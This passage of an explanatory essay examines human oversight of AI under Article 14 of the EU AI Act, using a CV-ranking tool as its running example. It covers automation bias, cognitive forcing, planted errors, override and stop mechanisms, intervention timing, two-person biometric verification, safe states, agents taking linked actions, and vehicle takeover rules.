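| Physician wrong at first, system right: she switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right at first, system wrong: she kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

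The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the supporting sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found a wrong answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. The experiment also had no condition without citations, so it can't show that citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers.

It was reasonable to give weight to the sources. The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. The danger is in the remaining 7% of sourced answers, which were wrong even though most raters saw a supporting source.

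### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that interrupts people and makes them think before they can accept an answer. In the simplest version, a recruiter records her own decision on an applicant before the tool shows its score. This should counter anchoring, because she reads the CV before she sees the score.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs meant to force people to think about an AI's advice. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike them. The benefit also went disproportionately to participants who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition"), so recruiters who most want to get through a pile of applications may benefit least.

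*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested different forcing questions on 214 people doing writing tasks with AI help. The AI first wrote a plan and then a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and a second had to consider what would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both appeared no better and possibly worse. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a provider that chooses a design by asking customers which they prefer may well choose a less effective one.

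Not all the evidence favours forcing. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all committed to an answer before seeing the system's, yet they still abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong one seemed to have a source behind it. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judging hotel reviews mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was good or bad. Deciding first can protect people who have good reasons for their answer, but it may only make people who were guessing stubborn.

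The order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions may also matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. If the recruiter has to judge all 200 applicants before she sees a score, she needs the full ten hours that her employer bought the tool to save. In hiring, it is practical only for a selection of files.

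### Showing the output only for some cases

The tool can also withhold its output when that output is likely to mislead. For the knee scans, Wang and colleagues used their results to model when the AI's diagnosis was more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct her, and suggested withholding it in those cases. They estimated that this would reduce automation bias by roughly 40%. That estimate is based on existing data, and clinicians might behave differently once they knew that the AI was withholding some diagnoses.

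Hiring software could reduce overreliance by withholding a score when it has probably misread a CV. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which software extracts facts from the CV (parsing), turns them into numbers it can compare with the job description, then scores and ranks the applicants. Parsing is difficult because people lay out and phrase their CVs in so many ways. If the software finds almost no work experience in a four-page CV, it has probably misread the document, and it could show "not scored, please read" instead of a low score. A recruiter might then give a fair reading to an applicant who would otherwise have been ranked 60th.

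Hiding outputs loses some good advice on hard cases, where the recruiter may need it most. She might also take a missing score as a bad sign, or assume that every score she sees has passed some check. The provider should tell her why a score is missing.

### Planted errors

Airport security has used planted errors for years. Software inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. This measures how many threats she finds during ordinary work. It also means she sees threats more often, which should keep her attentive.

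Some laboratory evidence supports the second effect. Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people often miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that this happened mainly because people raised their threshold, demanding more evidence before they reported a target. Most attempts to correct this failed, but a short practice period with frequent targets and full feedback helped. People then kept a better threshold even when targets became rare again. However, they were searching artificial images, not judging job applicants.

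AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that applies the same idea to AI. In its insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, which makes sense when real applicants would get false scores. That concern doesn't seem to rule out adding a fictional applicant to a live list, as long as the software removes him before any invitations go out. An unsuitable fictional applicant in the top five would test whether the recruiter follows bad advice. A strong one near the bottom would test whether she ever opens the low-ranked files. The second test is more important, because her employer otherwise never learns about the good applicants she missed.

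An employer needs many such tests to measure a recruiter's detection rate precisely. If she finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, or she will only get better at spotting fictional CVs. She may also resent being tested, especially if her employer uses the results against her.

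### What only the employer can provide

The provider can supply a practice mode, but the employer has to schedule the practice and choose the files. Practice on known failures should make the recruiter better at telling the tool's errors from its correct outputs, whereas a warning mostly makes her quicker to suspect an error. Direct evidence is scarce. The medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* practised with a chatbot, but nothing suggests that they practised on its typical mistakes, as an employer could arrange. Such practice covers only known failures, and an update to the tool can make it obsolete.

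The case for limiting workload is stronger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure increased the advice's influence on people's final judgements. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency is linked to having other tasks to do. A recruiter with nine seconds per file will rely on the ranking even if its interface is well designed.

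Breaks help people stay attentive during monotonous work. In a 1948 experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watching a moving pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. EU aviation-security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. There seems to be no comparable limit for people who oversee AI. A 20-minute limit would be arbitrary for recruiters, since reading CVs is more varied than watching a pointer, but having them check AI rankings all day without other work is hard to defend.

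### Overseers slip back into doing the task

An overseer with enough time may still use it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most started regrading every answer themselves, and found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout had made her fall back into old habits of marking exams.

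The participants then designed paper versions of a better interface. All four groups included a way to sort or group the tests, for example to bring up students who had only just failed. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because these had encouraged them to regrade everything. Others added reminders to take a break or to finish after a set time. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying to produce 12 points for designers to consider, such as variety, feedback, contact with other overseers and a clear division of tasks between the person and the AI.

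A study with twelve participants and paper prototypes can show what overseers want, but not whether the designs would help them catch more errors. Some of the participants' requests also conflict with good oversight. Several wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, which Faas et al. warn may increase bias. One group wanted overseers to be able to ask the AI to grade again, but not to change grades directly. In a high-risk system, that would probably breach Article 14(4)(d), because overseers could not override the AI's grade themselves.

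### Does a warning satisfy Article 14(4)(b)?

If point (b) is read literally, a warning is enough as long as it keeps the overseer aware of the bias. The word "remain" suggests that a single slide in an induction course isn't enough, but a provider could address this by repeating the warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider's warning about automation bias must actually make people aware of it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they apply the same standard to the measures under point (b). They argue that this requirement means nothing if nobody checks whether a warning worked. Since awareness is meant to reduce the bias, they add that if the bias still occurs, that could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

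The argument for checking whether the warning works is convincing. The inference from bias to a failure of duty is weaker, because a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it, as the interviews in the knee study suggest. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for limiting its remedies to raising awareness, so they seem to accept that point (b) requires nothing more. They suggest that legislators may have chosen the weak wording because research on the causes and remedies was unsettled.

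A duty to reduce overreliance is easier to find in paragraphs 1 and 3 of Article 14, which require effective oversight and commensurate measures. Together they plausibly oblige the provider of the ranking tool to test its oversight measures and use better ones where practicable. If the provider knows from its own tests that recruiters ignore the warning, and it could easily withhold unreliable scores, the warning alone shouldn't be enough.

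On this reading, the standard rises as research advances. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a provider could have said with some justification that nobody knew what worked. That is harder to say now that a randomised trial has found a benefit from a traffic-light signal. The provider can still object that the trial involved doctors, and that an authority shouldn't fine it over a contested interpretation. This objection has some force until a court or a harmonised standard settles the matter.

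### Overcorrection

A measure can reduce overreliance and still make the results worse. Suppose a tool marks with 95% accuracy, and a recruiter checking it rejects 60% of the wrong marks and 2% of the right ones. Together they reach 96.1% accuracy. Now suppose that constant warnings lower her threshold for rejecting a mark, without making her any worse at telling right marks from wrong ones, and she rejects 78% of the wrong marks and 6% of the right ones. In every 1,000 marks, she now misses 11 errors instead of 20, but she wrongly rejects 57 right marks instead of 19. Accuracy falls to 93.2%, which is worse than the tool alone.

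The physicians in the citation study showed the same trade-off. When no source seemed to support the system, they resisted 92% of its wrong answers but failed to adopt 33 of its 50 right ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to reject good advice. An experiment that tests only wrong advice can't detect when people reject good advice, so a measure that made them reject everything would look perfect.

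Article 14 gives providers little reason to worry about overcorrection, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider could go beyond the article's wording, anticipate both overreliance and overcorrection, and choose the design with the least expected harm. For the ranking tool, this might mean encouraging doubt only about rejections, where a missed error does more harm than a wrong override.

### The recruiter's new screen and working day

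The employer again has one post and 200 applications. This time it gives the recruiter about three and a half hours, in blocks of less than an hour with other work in between.

She begins with 20 applications that the tool has drawn at random, and decides on each before she sees any score. The experiments on cognitive forcing support deciding first, and using only a sample limits the work to an hour. Because the sample is random, it also shows what the tool is missing. If one in ten of the tool's rejections is wrong, 20 files have an almost 90% chance of containing at least one such mistake. If only one in 50 is wrong, the chance falls to about a third, so the employer should add up the results over several vacancies.

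The tool then shows where its assessments differ from hers, and she takes ten minutes to go through the differences. For each applicant, the screen puts the facts the software extracted next to the lines of the CV they came from. If the software found two years of experience where the CV describes eight, she can see the mistake in seconds. The tool doesn't give general praise such as "strong overall fit", which she could check only by assessing the applicant herself.

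Next she spends another hour reading up to 20 files that the tool left unscored because it could not parse them properly. The support for this step is weaker, consisting of an estimate from the knee study and the wishes of a few workshop participants.

Then she reads the tool's top 15 in random order, with the scores hidden until she has chosen five. That takes 45 minutes and should limit anchoring. She has half an hour left to compare her choice with the ranking, change either and record her reasons. The screen has no button for accepting the whole list, because such a button would make agreeing with the tool much easier than disagreeing. The screen displays the tool's tested accuracy for each type of CV instead of a general warning, much as the physicians in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial saw a benchmark figure.

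The employer runs a practice round on the tool's past mistakes whenever the provider updates the model, and occasionally adds a fictional applicant to a live list. It counts the good rankings the reviewer rejects as well as the bad ones she accepts. It also asks her to give reasons for a sample of both her agreements and her disagreements with the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Asking only about disagreements would therefore push her towards accepting the ranking.

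Nobody has tested these changes in combination, and Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that two helpful measures can work badly together. The employer would do better to introduce them one at a time and keep those that improve her decisions.

Even then, the recruiter reads at most 55 of the 200 applications. If the tool misreads the CV of the woman in 60th place without detecting the error, the recruiter will read her application only if it falls in the random sample, a one-in-ten chance. Every 20 files added to the sample would raise that chance by ten percentage points and take another hour of staff time.

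## How disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping work

Suppose the random sample includes the woman in 60th place, and the recruiter sees that she belongs on the shortlist. If the tool's ranking hasn't taken effect yet, the recruiter can set it aside or change it. Once it has, the recruiter can only undo it, and some of its consequences may be permanent.

### From ranking to rejection letter

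Suppose a hiring tool finishes ranking 200 applicants at 1 p.m. on Monday, and the employer's software will send five invitations and 195 rejections at noon on Wednesday. The recruiter has 47 hours to disregard or override the ranking. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this period, before an output takes effect, as the time when oversight can matter most.

| Intervention | What the recruiter does | When | What the log should hold | What it does for the woman ranked 60th |
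|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Closes the ranking and decides from the applications | Before the letters go | That she decided without the tool, and about whom | She gets a decision that doesn't depend on her score |
| Override | Puts number 60 on the shortlist in place of one of the five | Before the letters go | The tool's shortlist and the recruiter's | She gets her invitation on time |
| Reverse | Withdraws a rejection | After the letters go | What took effect, when, and who else received it | She gets an interview if the post is still open |
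| Stop | Halts the tool | At any time | The time, the reason and the unfinished applications | Nothing by itself |

The recruiter can only disregard the tool's ranking if she can work without the tool. She needs all 200 applications in readable form, not just the five that the tool put forward. The employer also has to keep the ranking out of later steps. If it stays in the database as the default, Wednesday's mailing may use it even though the recruiter didn't. Disregarding works best before she has looked at the ranking, because she can't forget it afterward.

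Article 14(4)(d) lets her disregard the tool "in any particular situation", so she could use it for ordinary CVs and decide alone on those with unusual wording.

Punzi and colleagues argue that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a score so that they can detect errors and potentially override the score. A hiring tool built on another company's closed language model may not be able to show this, because that company can withhold technical details as trade secrets. A recruiter who disagreed with the score would then be unable to tell whether the tool had misread the CV or weighed something she had overlooked.

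An override also affects a second applicant. If there are only five interview places, inviting applicant number 60 means dropping someone else. A recruiter who can add a name without being shown whom it removes sees only part of what she is deciding.

AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or took and the action the responsible person finally took. In hiring, for example, if the log holds only the final shortlist, nobody can tell later whether the recruiter overrode the system or whether the override improved the result. The software can save both versions without any input from the recruiter.

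If she finds the mistake on Thursday, she can change "rejected" to "invited" in the database within seconds. Undoing the effect on the applicant takes longer, because the employer has to tell the applicant that the letter was wrong, offer an interview on the same terms as the others, and keep the post open until the interview has taken place. The applicant may have accepted another job by then. If the employer has already signed a contract with someone else, it may be able to offer little more than an apology and a place in the next round.

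When nobody at the employer notices the mistake, the applicant has to raise it herself. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. Article 86 entitles anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could reveal that the tool misread her CV, but Article 86 does not oblige the employer to decide again.

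The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight, also lists an accessible way to appeal. An appeal helps this applicant only if someone who can reopen the shortlist receives it before the employer fills the post.

Stopping the tool prevents new outputs but does not change past ones. The recruiter would stop it if she expected the next outputs to be wrong too, for instance after it had scored every applicant at zero. She would still have to override the rankings that had not taken effect and reverse those that had. Somebody would also have to look for every applicant affected by the fault, including those who had applied for vacancies that other recruiters handled.

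The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factories where any worker can halt production. An overseer who suspects a systemic problem should be able to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. Suspicion is the right standard because, if a recruiter had to prove that a hiring tool was faulty before pausing it, the tool would keep ranking people in the meantime.

### Controls that work only on screen

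A button labelled "override" may not override anything. Suppose a hiring tool emails a rejection to everyone ranked below 50th as soon as it finishes, but the recruiter's screen still shows an "override" button beside number 60. By the time the recruiter presses it, the applicant has had the rejection for a day. The button now reverses a decision that has already taken effect, and unless it also sends the applicant a new email, it only changes a database entry.

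Small differences in effort matter too. If accepting the shortlist takes one click but each change takes two minutes to justify in writing, a recruiter with half an hour could make at most 15 changes.

One measure in the EDPS checklist could cause this problem. The checklist recommends a formal way to resolve disagreements between a person and a system that reports high confidence, with a tie-breaker and, if necessary, escalation to senior management. This may catch some bad overrides. But if a manager has to confirm the recruiter's decision before it stands, the recruiter loses the power to decide alone whenever she disagrees with a tool that reports high confidence. It would be better to let her decision take effect and have someone review it afterwards.

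Polish job centres had a working override that staff could hardly use. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, so a test of the software alone would have found nothing wrong with the override. According to the EDPS, however, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

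An override can also fail because the system repeats the action that was overridden. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when it received a false sensor reading. Pilots could counter each push with a switch, but the software could push again seconds later. The EDPS cites the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019 as an example of people struggling to override automation they had not been able to understand or train for properly. A hiring tool that recalculates its ranking every night could cause a similar, though far less dangerous, problem. If a recruiter moves the applicant ranked 60th onto the shortlist on Tuesday, the tool could return the applicant to 60th place by Wednesday morning. For the override to work, the tool has to keep the recruiter's change when it recalculates.

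Reversal probably fails most often when other organisations have already acted on the output. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and according to the EDPS about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the algorithm's A-level grades within days, but universities had already used them to turn applicants away, and correcting a grade did not by itself restore a student's place. In hiring, the tool's scores might pass to a recruitment agency or to a pool of candidates for later vacancies, so an employer has to know where a score went in order to reverse it.

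### The timing condition

An intervention prevents harm only if the overseer can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The time to notice and the time until harm both start when the system produces the wrong output. The time to decide starts when the overseer notices the problem, and the time to act starts when she has decided. In the hiring example, the harm comes after 47 hours, when the letters go out. If the recruiter opens the misjudged application after 22 hours, thinks about it for half an hour and changes the shortlist in a minute, she has about a day to spare. If the letters went out after ten minutes, she could not stop them in time, whatever her training or authority.

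The time to act includes the system's own delay. If the tool finishes the current batch of 500 emails before stopping, the recruiter's stop command takes effect only when the batch ends. The time to notice is harder to estimate, and the recruiter may never notice a problem. If a low score looks like any other, she has no reason to open the file, however long she has.

The EDPS checklist recommends measuring operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide failures. If an overseer reacts in 20 seconds in nine cases and in five minutes in the tenth, her average is 48 seconds. If harm occurs after one minute, the average suggests that she is fast enough, although she reacts too late in one case out of ten. Measuring how often she reacts in time, including the cases in which she never reacts, would be more useful.

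How long a person has to intervene also depends on which harm they are trying to prevent. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. A later human assessment that clears a suspect may prevent a wrongful charge, but the police have already stopped and searched her. To prevent the search, someone would have to intervene before the arrest, which may come only minutes after the system's alert.

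Some harm accumulates for as long as a tool keeps running. If a tool wrongly rejects 20 people an hour and a recruiter stops it after three hours, 60 applicants have already been wrongly rejected, though stopping it protects those who come later. An employer that wants no more than ten wrong rejections from such a fault needs someone to notice it and stop the tool within half an hour. The employer can also slow the tool down so that it rejects fewer people before someone stops it.

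DIN's table of contents for the draft European standard on human oversight lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing. It also lists a clause called "Reaction timeframe" and another on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention.

### When nobody can be fast enough

If people can't react in time, the provider and deployer can delay the output's effect. Holding rejection letters for two days does applicants little harm and gives the recruiter time to review them. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to check the output, and it would do harm in some systems, such as one that balances a power grid.

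AESIA prefers that a person validate each action of a high-risk system beforehand, even when there are many, rather than reverse actions the system has already taken on its own, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. The argument is sound, but validating every action can require many staff. A person who needs three minutes for each output can validate 160 in an eight-hour day, so a system that produces 1,000 a day needs seven such people. A single person would have less than half a minute for each output, which is too little to validate it properly.

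Limits set beforehand work without anyone watching. An employer might block a hiring tool from rejecting applicants whose CVs it could not read properly, or a drug pump might have a maximum dose that its software can't exceed. But someone has to know in advance which outputs are dangerous. A maximum dose prevents a tenfold overdose, but not a dose within the limit that is wrong for the patient.

Automatic stops can react to patterns that no single output reveals. Punzi and colleagues suggest alerts when a measure of the tool's behaviour crosses a safety threshold, for example when its rankings shift suddenly or it systematically rejects applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds. Suppose a tool normally rejects 60 of every 100 applicants. The provider could make it pause when it rejects more than 75 in a batch of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 batches if the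 applicants were similar to the usual ones. This would catch a serious fault within one batch, but it wouldn't help a single applicant whose CV the tool misread, because one more rejection hardly changes the total.

Later review finds some of the remaining mistakes. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling decision logs, for example 10% of them, and including both positive and negative outcomes. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 people in a month, a 10% sample has an 88% chance of containing at least one of them, but on average it contains only two. The other 18 stay rejected unless the reviewer works out why the tool failed and searches for similar cases.

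None of these measures makes a bad system acceptable. The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient and it should not go into production until the design is fixed.

### Two people for every biometric match

For one kind of system, remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) of the AI Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have *separately* verified and confirmed it. These systems compare people's faces or other physical features with a database to find out who they are, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Unlocking a phone with one's face doesn't count, because the phone only confirms a claimed identity.

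Suppose a stadium operator, where the law allows it, compares visitors with a list of banned fans, and the system produces 100 false matches in a season. If a single reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them, 20 innocent visitors face being turned away. If a second reviewer also wrongly confirms 20%, independently of the first, both confirm only four of the false matches.

Now suppose the second reviewer sees that her colleague has already confirmed the match. She assumes he looked carefully and goes along with 60% of his wrong confirmations. Twelve false matches now get through, so the stadium gets much less than two full checks from its two reviewers. In general, the share of false matches that get through is the first reviewer's error rate multiplied by the second's error rate *in the cases where the first was wrong*, and that second rate rises when she knows his answer.

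These figures are invented. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second won't make them fully independent, because a blurred image or a close resemblance can mislead both. Requiring a second check also means that fewer genuine matches are confirmed. If each reviewer correctly confirms 90% of them, two independent reviewers both confirm only 81%.

The word "separately" suggests that each reviewer should judge independently. Recital 73 weakens this somewhat by allowing the system's operator to be one of the two, and by saying that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough. Such a log would show two confirmations even if the second person had not looked at the face. The EDPS also recommends independent oversight by more than one person for other high-stakes decisions, and asks organisations to document how often operators agree and disagree. These records could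 reveal that a second check is only nominal. Two independent reviewers with the error rates above would disagree on 32 of the 100 false matches, so a pair that almost never disagrees is probably not working independently.

Article 14(5) also leaves open what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The deployer could ask a third person and act if any two of the three confirm. If the reviewers are independent, about ten false matches would then get through instead of four. The article does not expressly forbid this, but a deployer that kept asking people until two had confirmed would defeat the purpose of the rule.

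The two-person requirement has a large exception. It does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can deprive people of their liberty, and a delay may let a dangerous person leave. The rest of Article 14 still applies. Under Article 26(10), the police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from a system that searches recorded material.

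The draft standard has clauses on preventing unreviewed identifications by technical means and on keeping reviewers independent, according to DIN's table of contents.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt in a safe state, a condition in which it no longer creates an unacceptable risk, so an off switch alone is not enough. This is easy for the ranking tool as long as the letters are held, but stopping a system that keeps something running may itself cause harm.

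A more automated version of AESIA's insulin pump could adjust the dose without a doctor. If it delivers too much insulin, stopping it may save the patient from dangerously low blood sugar. But a person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, so if the pump stays off for hours, her blood sugar can rise to a dangerous level. It might be safer to return the pump to a preset rate, sound an alarm and have her switch to injections if necessary, though even the preset rate is unsafe if her blood sugar is already too low. The right state for the pump depends on her condition at that moment, and the pump may be malfunctioning because its sensor misreads that condition.

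Power grids have a similar problem because supply and demand must match continuously. If an operator switches off a system that controls batteries and generators, the equipment may stay at its last settings, which become wrong as demand changes. If the equipment disconnects all at once, the sudden loss of power can cause the failure the operator wanted to prevent. A safer stop would pass control in steps to simpler automatic controls or to operators who have had some warning. The simpler controls need regular testing because they might otherwise go unused for years before anyone depends on them.

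AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supports. For the pump, the plan has to take effect at the moment of deactivation, or the patient goes without insulin in the meantime. The employer has more time but also needs a plan. When the recruiter stops the ranking tool, 200 people are still waiting for an answer, and reading their applications takes ten hours. If the employer lacks the staff to read them and is unwilling to postpone the interviews, it will be tempted to restart the tool before anyone has found the fault.

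DIN's table of contents for the draft standard lists "Safe state transition" separately from the clauses on changing an output.

### Agents that take many linked actions

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions through other software. A hiring agent might read the applications, update the database, email the applicants, book interviews and close the vacancy. Each action builds on earlier ones, so if the agent misreads a CV, it can give the applicant a low score, reject them and book an interview with someone else within a minute.

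The employer can meet the timing condition by making the agent wait for approval before each action. But if the agent takes 400 actions and the recruiter spends nine seconds on each, the approvals take her an hour, and most of the actions will be harmless. After 390 requests to open a file or save a score, she has little reason to read the next one carefully, even if it would send a rejection. If the software offers to approve everything automatically, she will probably accept.

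Automatic approval can be reasonable, because many actions can't hurt anyone. But it removes the wait before each action, so the recruiter can then prevent harm only by interrupting the agent. If the agent acts every three seconds and she needs 45 seconds to notice a mistake, decide and press stop, it will complete 15 more actions in that time. She can correct draft scores afterwards, but if the agent was sending emails, 15 people have already received them. The 45 seconds also assumes that she is watching, although the point of using an agent was to let her do something else.

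A developer can count how often users approve actions automatically or interrupt the agent, but these counts are hard to interpret. A user who rarely interrupts may have a reliable agent or may not be watching, while one who interrupts often may be supervising closely, correcting a poor agent or changing her mind about the task. A developer would learn more by counting the actions that took effect between a mistake and the interruption, and how many of them were irreversible.

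Checking only the final result is risky because small error rates add up over linked actions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 50 steps without a mistake in only about 60% of runs. In the other 40%, the steps have already taken effect by the time the recruiter sees the result.

It makes more sense to require approval just before actions that are hard to reverse. The agent could read, score and draft freely but have no permission to send letters. It would hold the 195 rejections until the recruiter had checked a sample. She would then make one decision with enough time and information instead of 400 hurried ones.

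It is difficult to know which actions are hard to reverse. At some employers, changing an applicant's status to "rejected" triggers an email from another program, even though the change looks like a harmless database entry. The provider may never have seen that program, so the employer has to check what each permitted action triggers before it lets the agent work unattended.

Stopping an agent partway through a task leaves the task unfinished. If the recruiter presses stop after the agent has sent 90 rejections, 105 applicants have heard nothing, and emails it has already scheduled may still go out. A proper stop would cancel those emails, withdraw the agent's access to the mail system and database, and give the recruiter a list of everything the agent had completed, so that she knows which 90 people to write to.

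## Cars in which a driver must take over

A driver on a motorway may have only seconds to work out what is wrong and correct her car, whereas an employer can hold its rejection letters for two days while a recruiter checks the ranking. Vehicle rules are therefore more precise than Article 14 about how to keep the driver attentive, how control passes to her and what the car must do if she doesn't respond.

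### Article 14 reaches cars only indirectly

Software that steers or brakes a car can be a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because its failure endangers people and the car needs outside approval before sale. But Article 2(2) exempts this software from most of the Act. In the version that the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted in July 2026, only Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include both main EU regulations on vehicle approval. (Three articles on supervised test programmes can also apply once a sector's own law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements.) Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not bind carmakers directly.

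Article 109 links the AI Act to automated vehicles indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, it adds a paragraph to Article 11 of the European Union's general vehicle safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019). When the Commission adopts technical rules for automated vehicles that concern AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. This has applied since 27 July 2026.

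Taking a requirement into account does not mean complying with it. The Commission could presumably consider the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, decide that a camera monitoring the driver does more for safety, and require the camera instead. It would have more trouble justifying rules that ignored oversight altogether.

Article 11 covers only cars that can drive for certain periods without continuous supervision and cars that need no driver. For the far more common cars whose driver must supervise throughout, the AI Act adds a similar clause to Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on vehicle approval.

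A private driver also has no employer to train her or limit her hours. The AI Act doesn't count someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so Article 26 would not help her even if it applied to cars. Almost all her protection from overreliance has to come from the manufacturer, the approval authority or her driving lessons.

### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver may do something else as long as she can take over when the car signals. At level 4 and above, the car does not depend on her to take over.

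Many countries, including those of the EU but not the United States, agree on common vehicle rules through UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system for roads with a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

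| | Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, throughout | The car, until the driver takes over |
| What the driver must answer | Warnings that she seems inattentive | A takeover request |
| Who must deal with a sudden obstacle | The driver, with the car's help | The car |
| What happens if she doesn't respond | The car stops | The car stops |

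### Driver assistance and the duty to avoid overreliance

The level 2 rules address overreliance more directly than the AI Act does. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that the better the system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and relax their supervision, sometimes to the point of confusing it with full automation. The manufacturer must "implement strategies to ensure mode awareness and avoid driver overreliance", where mode awareness means knowing which functions are on. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act only requires a provider to enable people to remain aware that they may rely on a system too much.

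A manufacturer demonstrates that its car prevents drivers from relying on it too much by meeting detailed rules on displays, monitoring and warnings. The manufacturer doesn't have to show how attentive drivers are after six months with the car. A car could therefore meet every rule even if many of its drivers relied on it too much.

Regulation 171 requires the car to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, her eyes are on the road, or both, and to warn her if not. If she ignores the warnings, the car must come to a safe stop. It must also warn her in good time when it detects that it is approaching a limit of its abilities. Manufacturers must document the limits that the car cannot detect and satisfy the approval authority that these don't make it unsafe. The car can't warn the driver about those limits, so only her own attention protects her.

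UNECE acknowledges that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand the information manufacturers give them. It also advises against advertising with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. Such terms matter because a driver may form an idea of what the car can do from its name and advertisements long before opening the manual.

### From takeover request to standstill

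By contrast, the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes automated lane keeping as performing the driving task instead of the driver. The system must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked section of lane at any speed at which it operates. While it is active, the driver may watch a film on the car's screen but may not leave her seat or sleep.

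Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a transition demand. It can follow a planned event, such as the exit she wants to take, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The car turns off the film as soon as it issues the request. It must also operate equipment she needs for driving, such as the wipers, lights and demister. If she doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within four seconds.

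The driver can take over by putting her hands back on the wheel, but Regulation 157 requires the car to also confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control, for example by checking that she is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. Otherwise, she could end the automated driving by reaching for the wheel while still finishing a text message.

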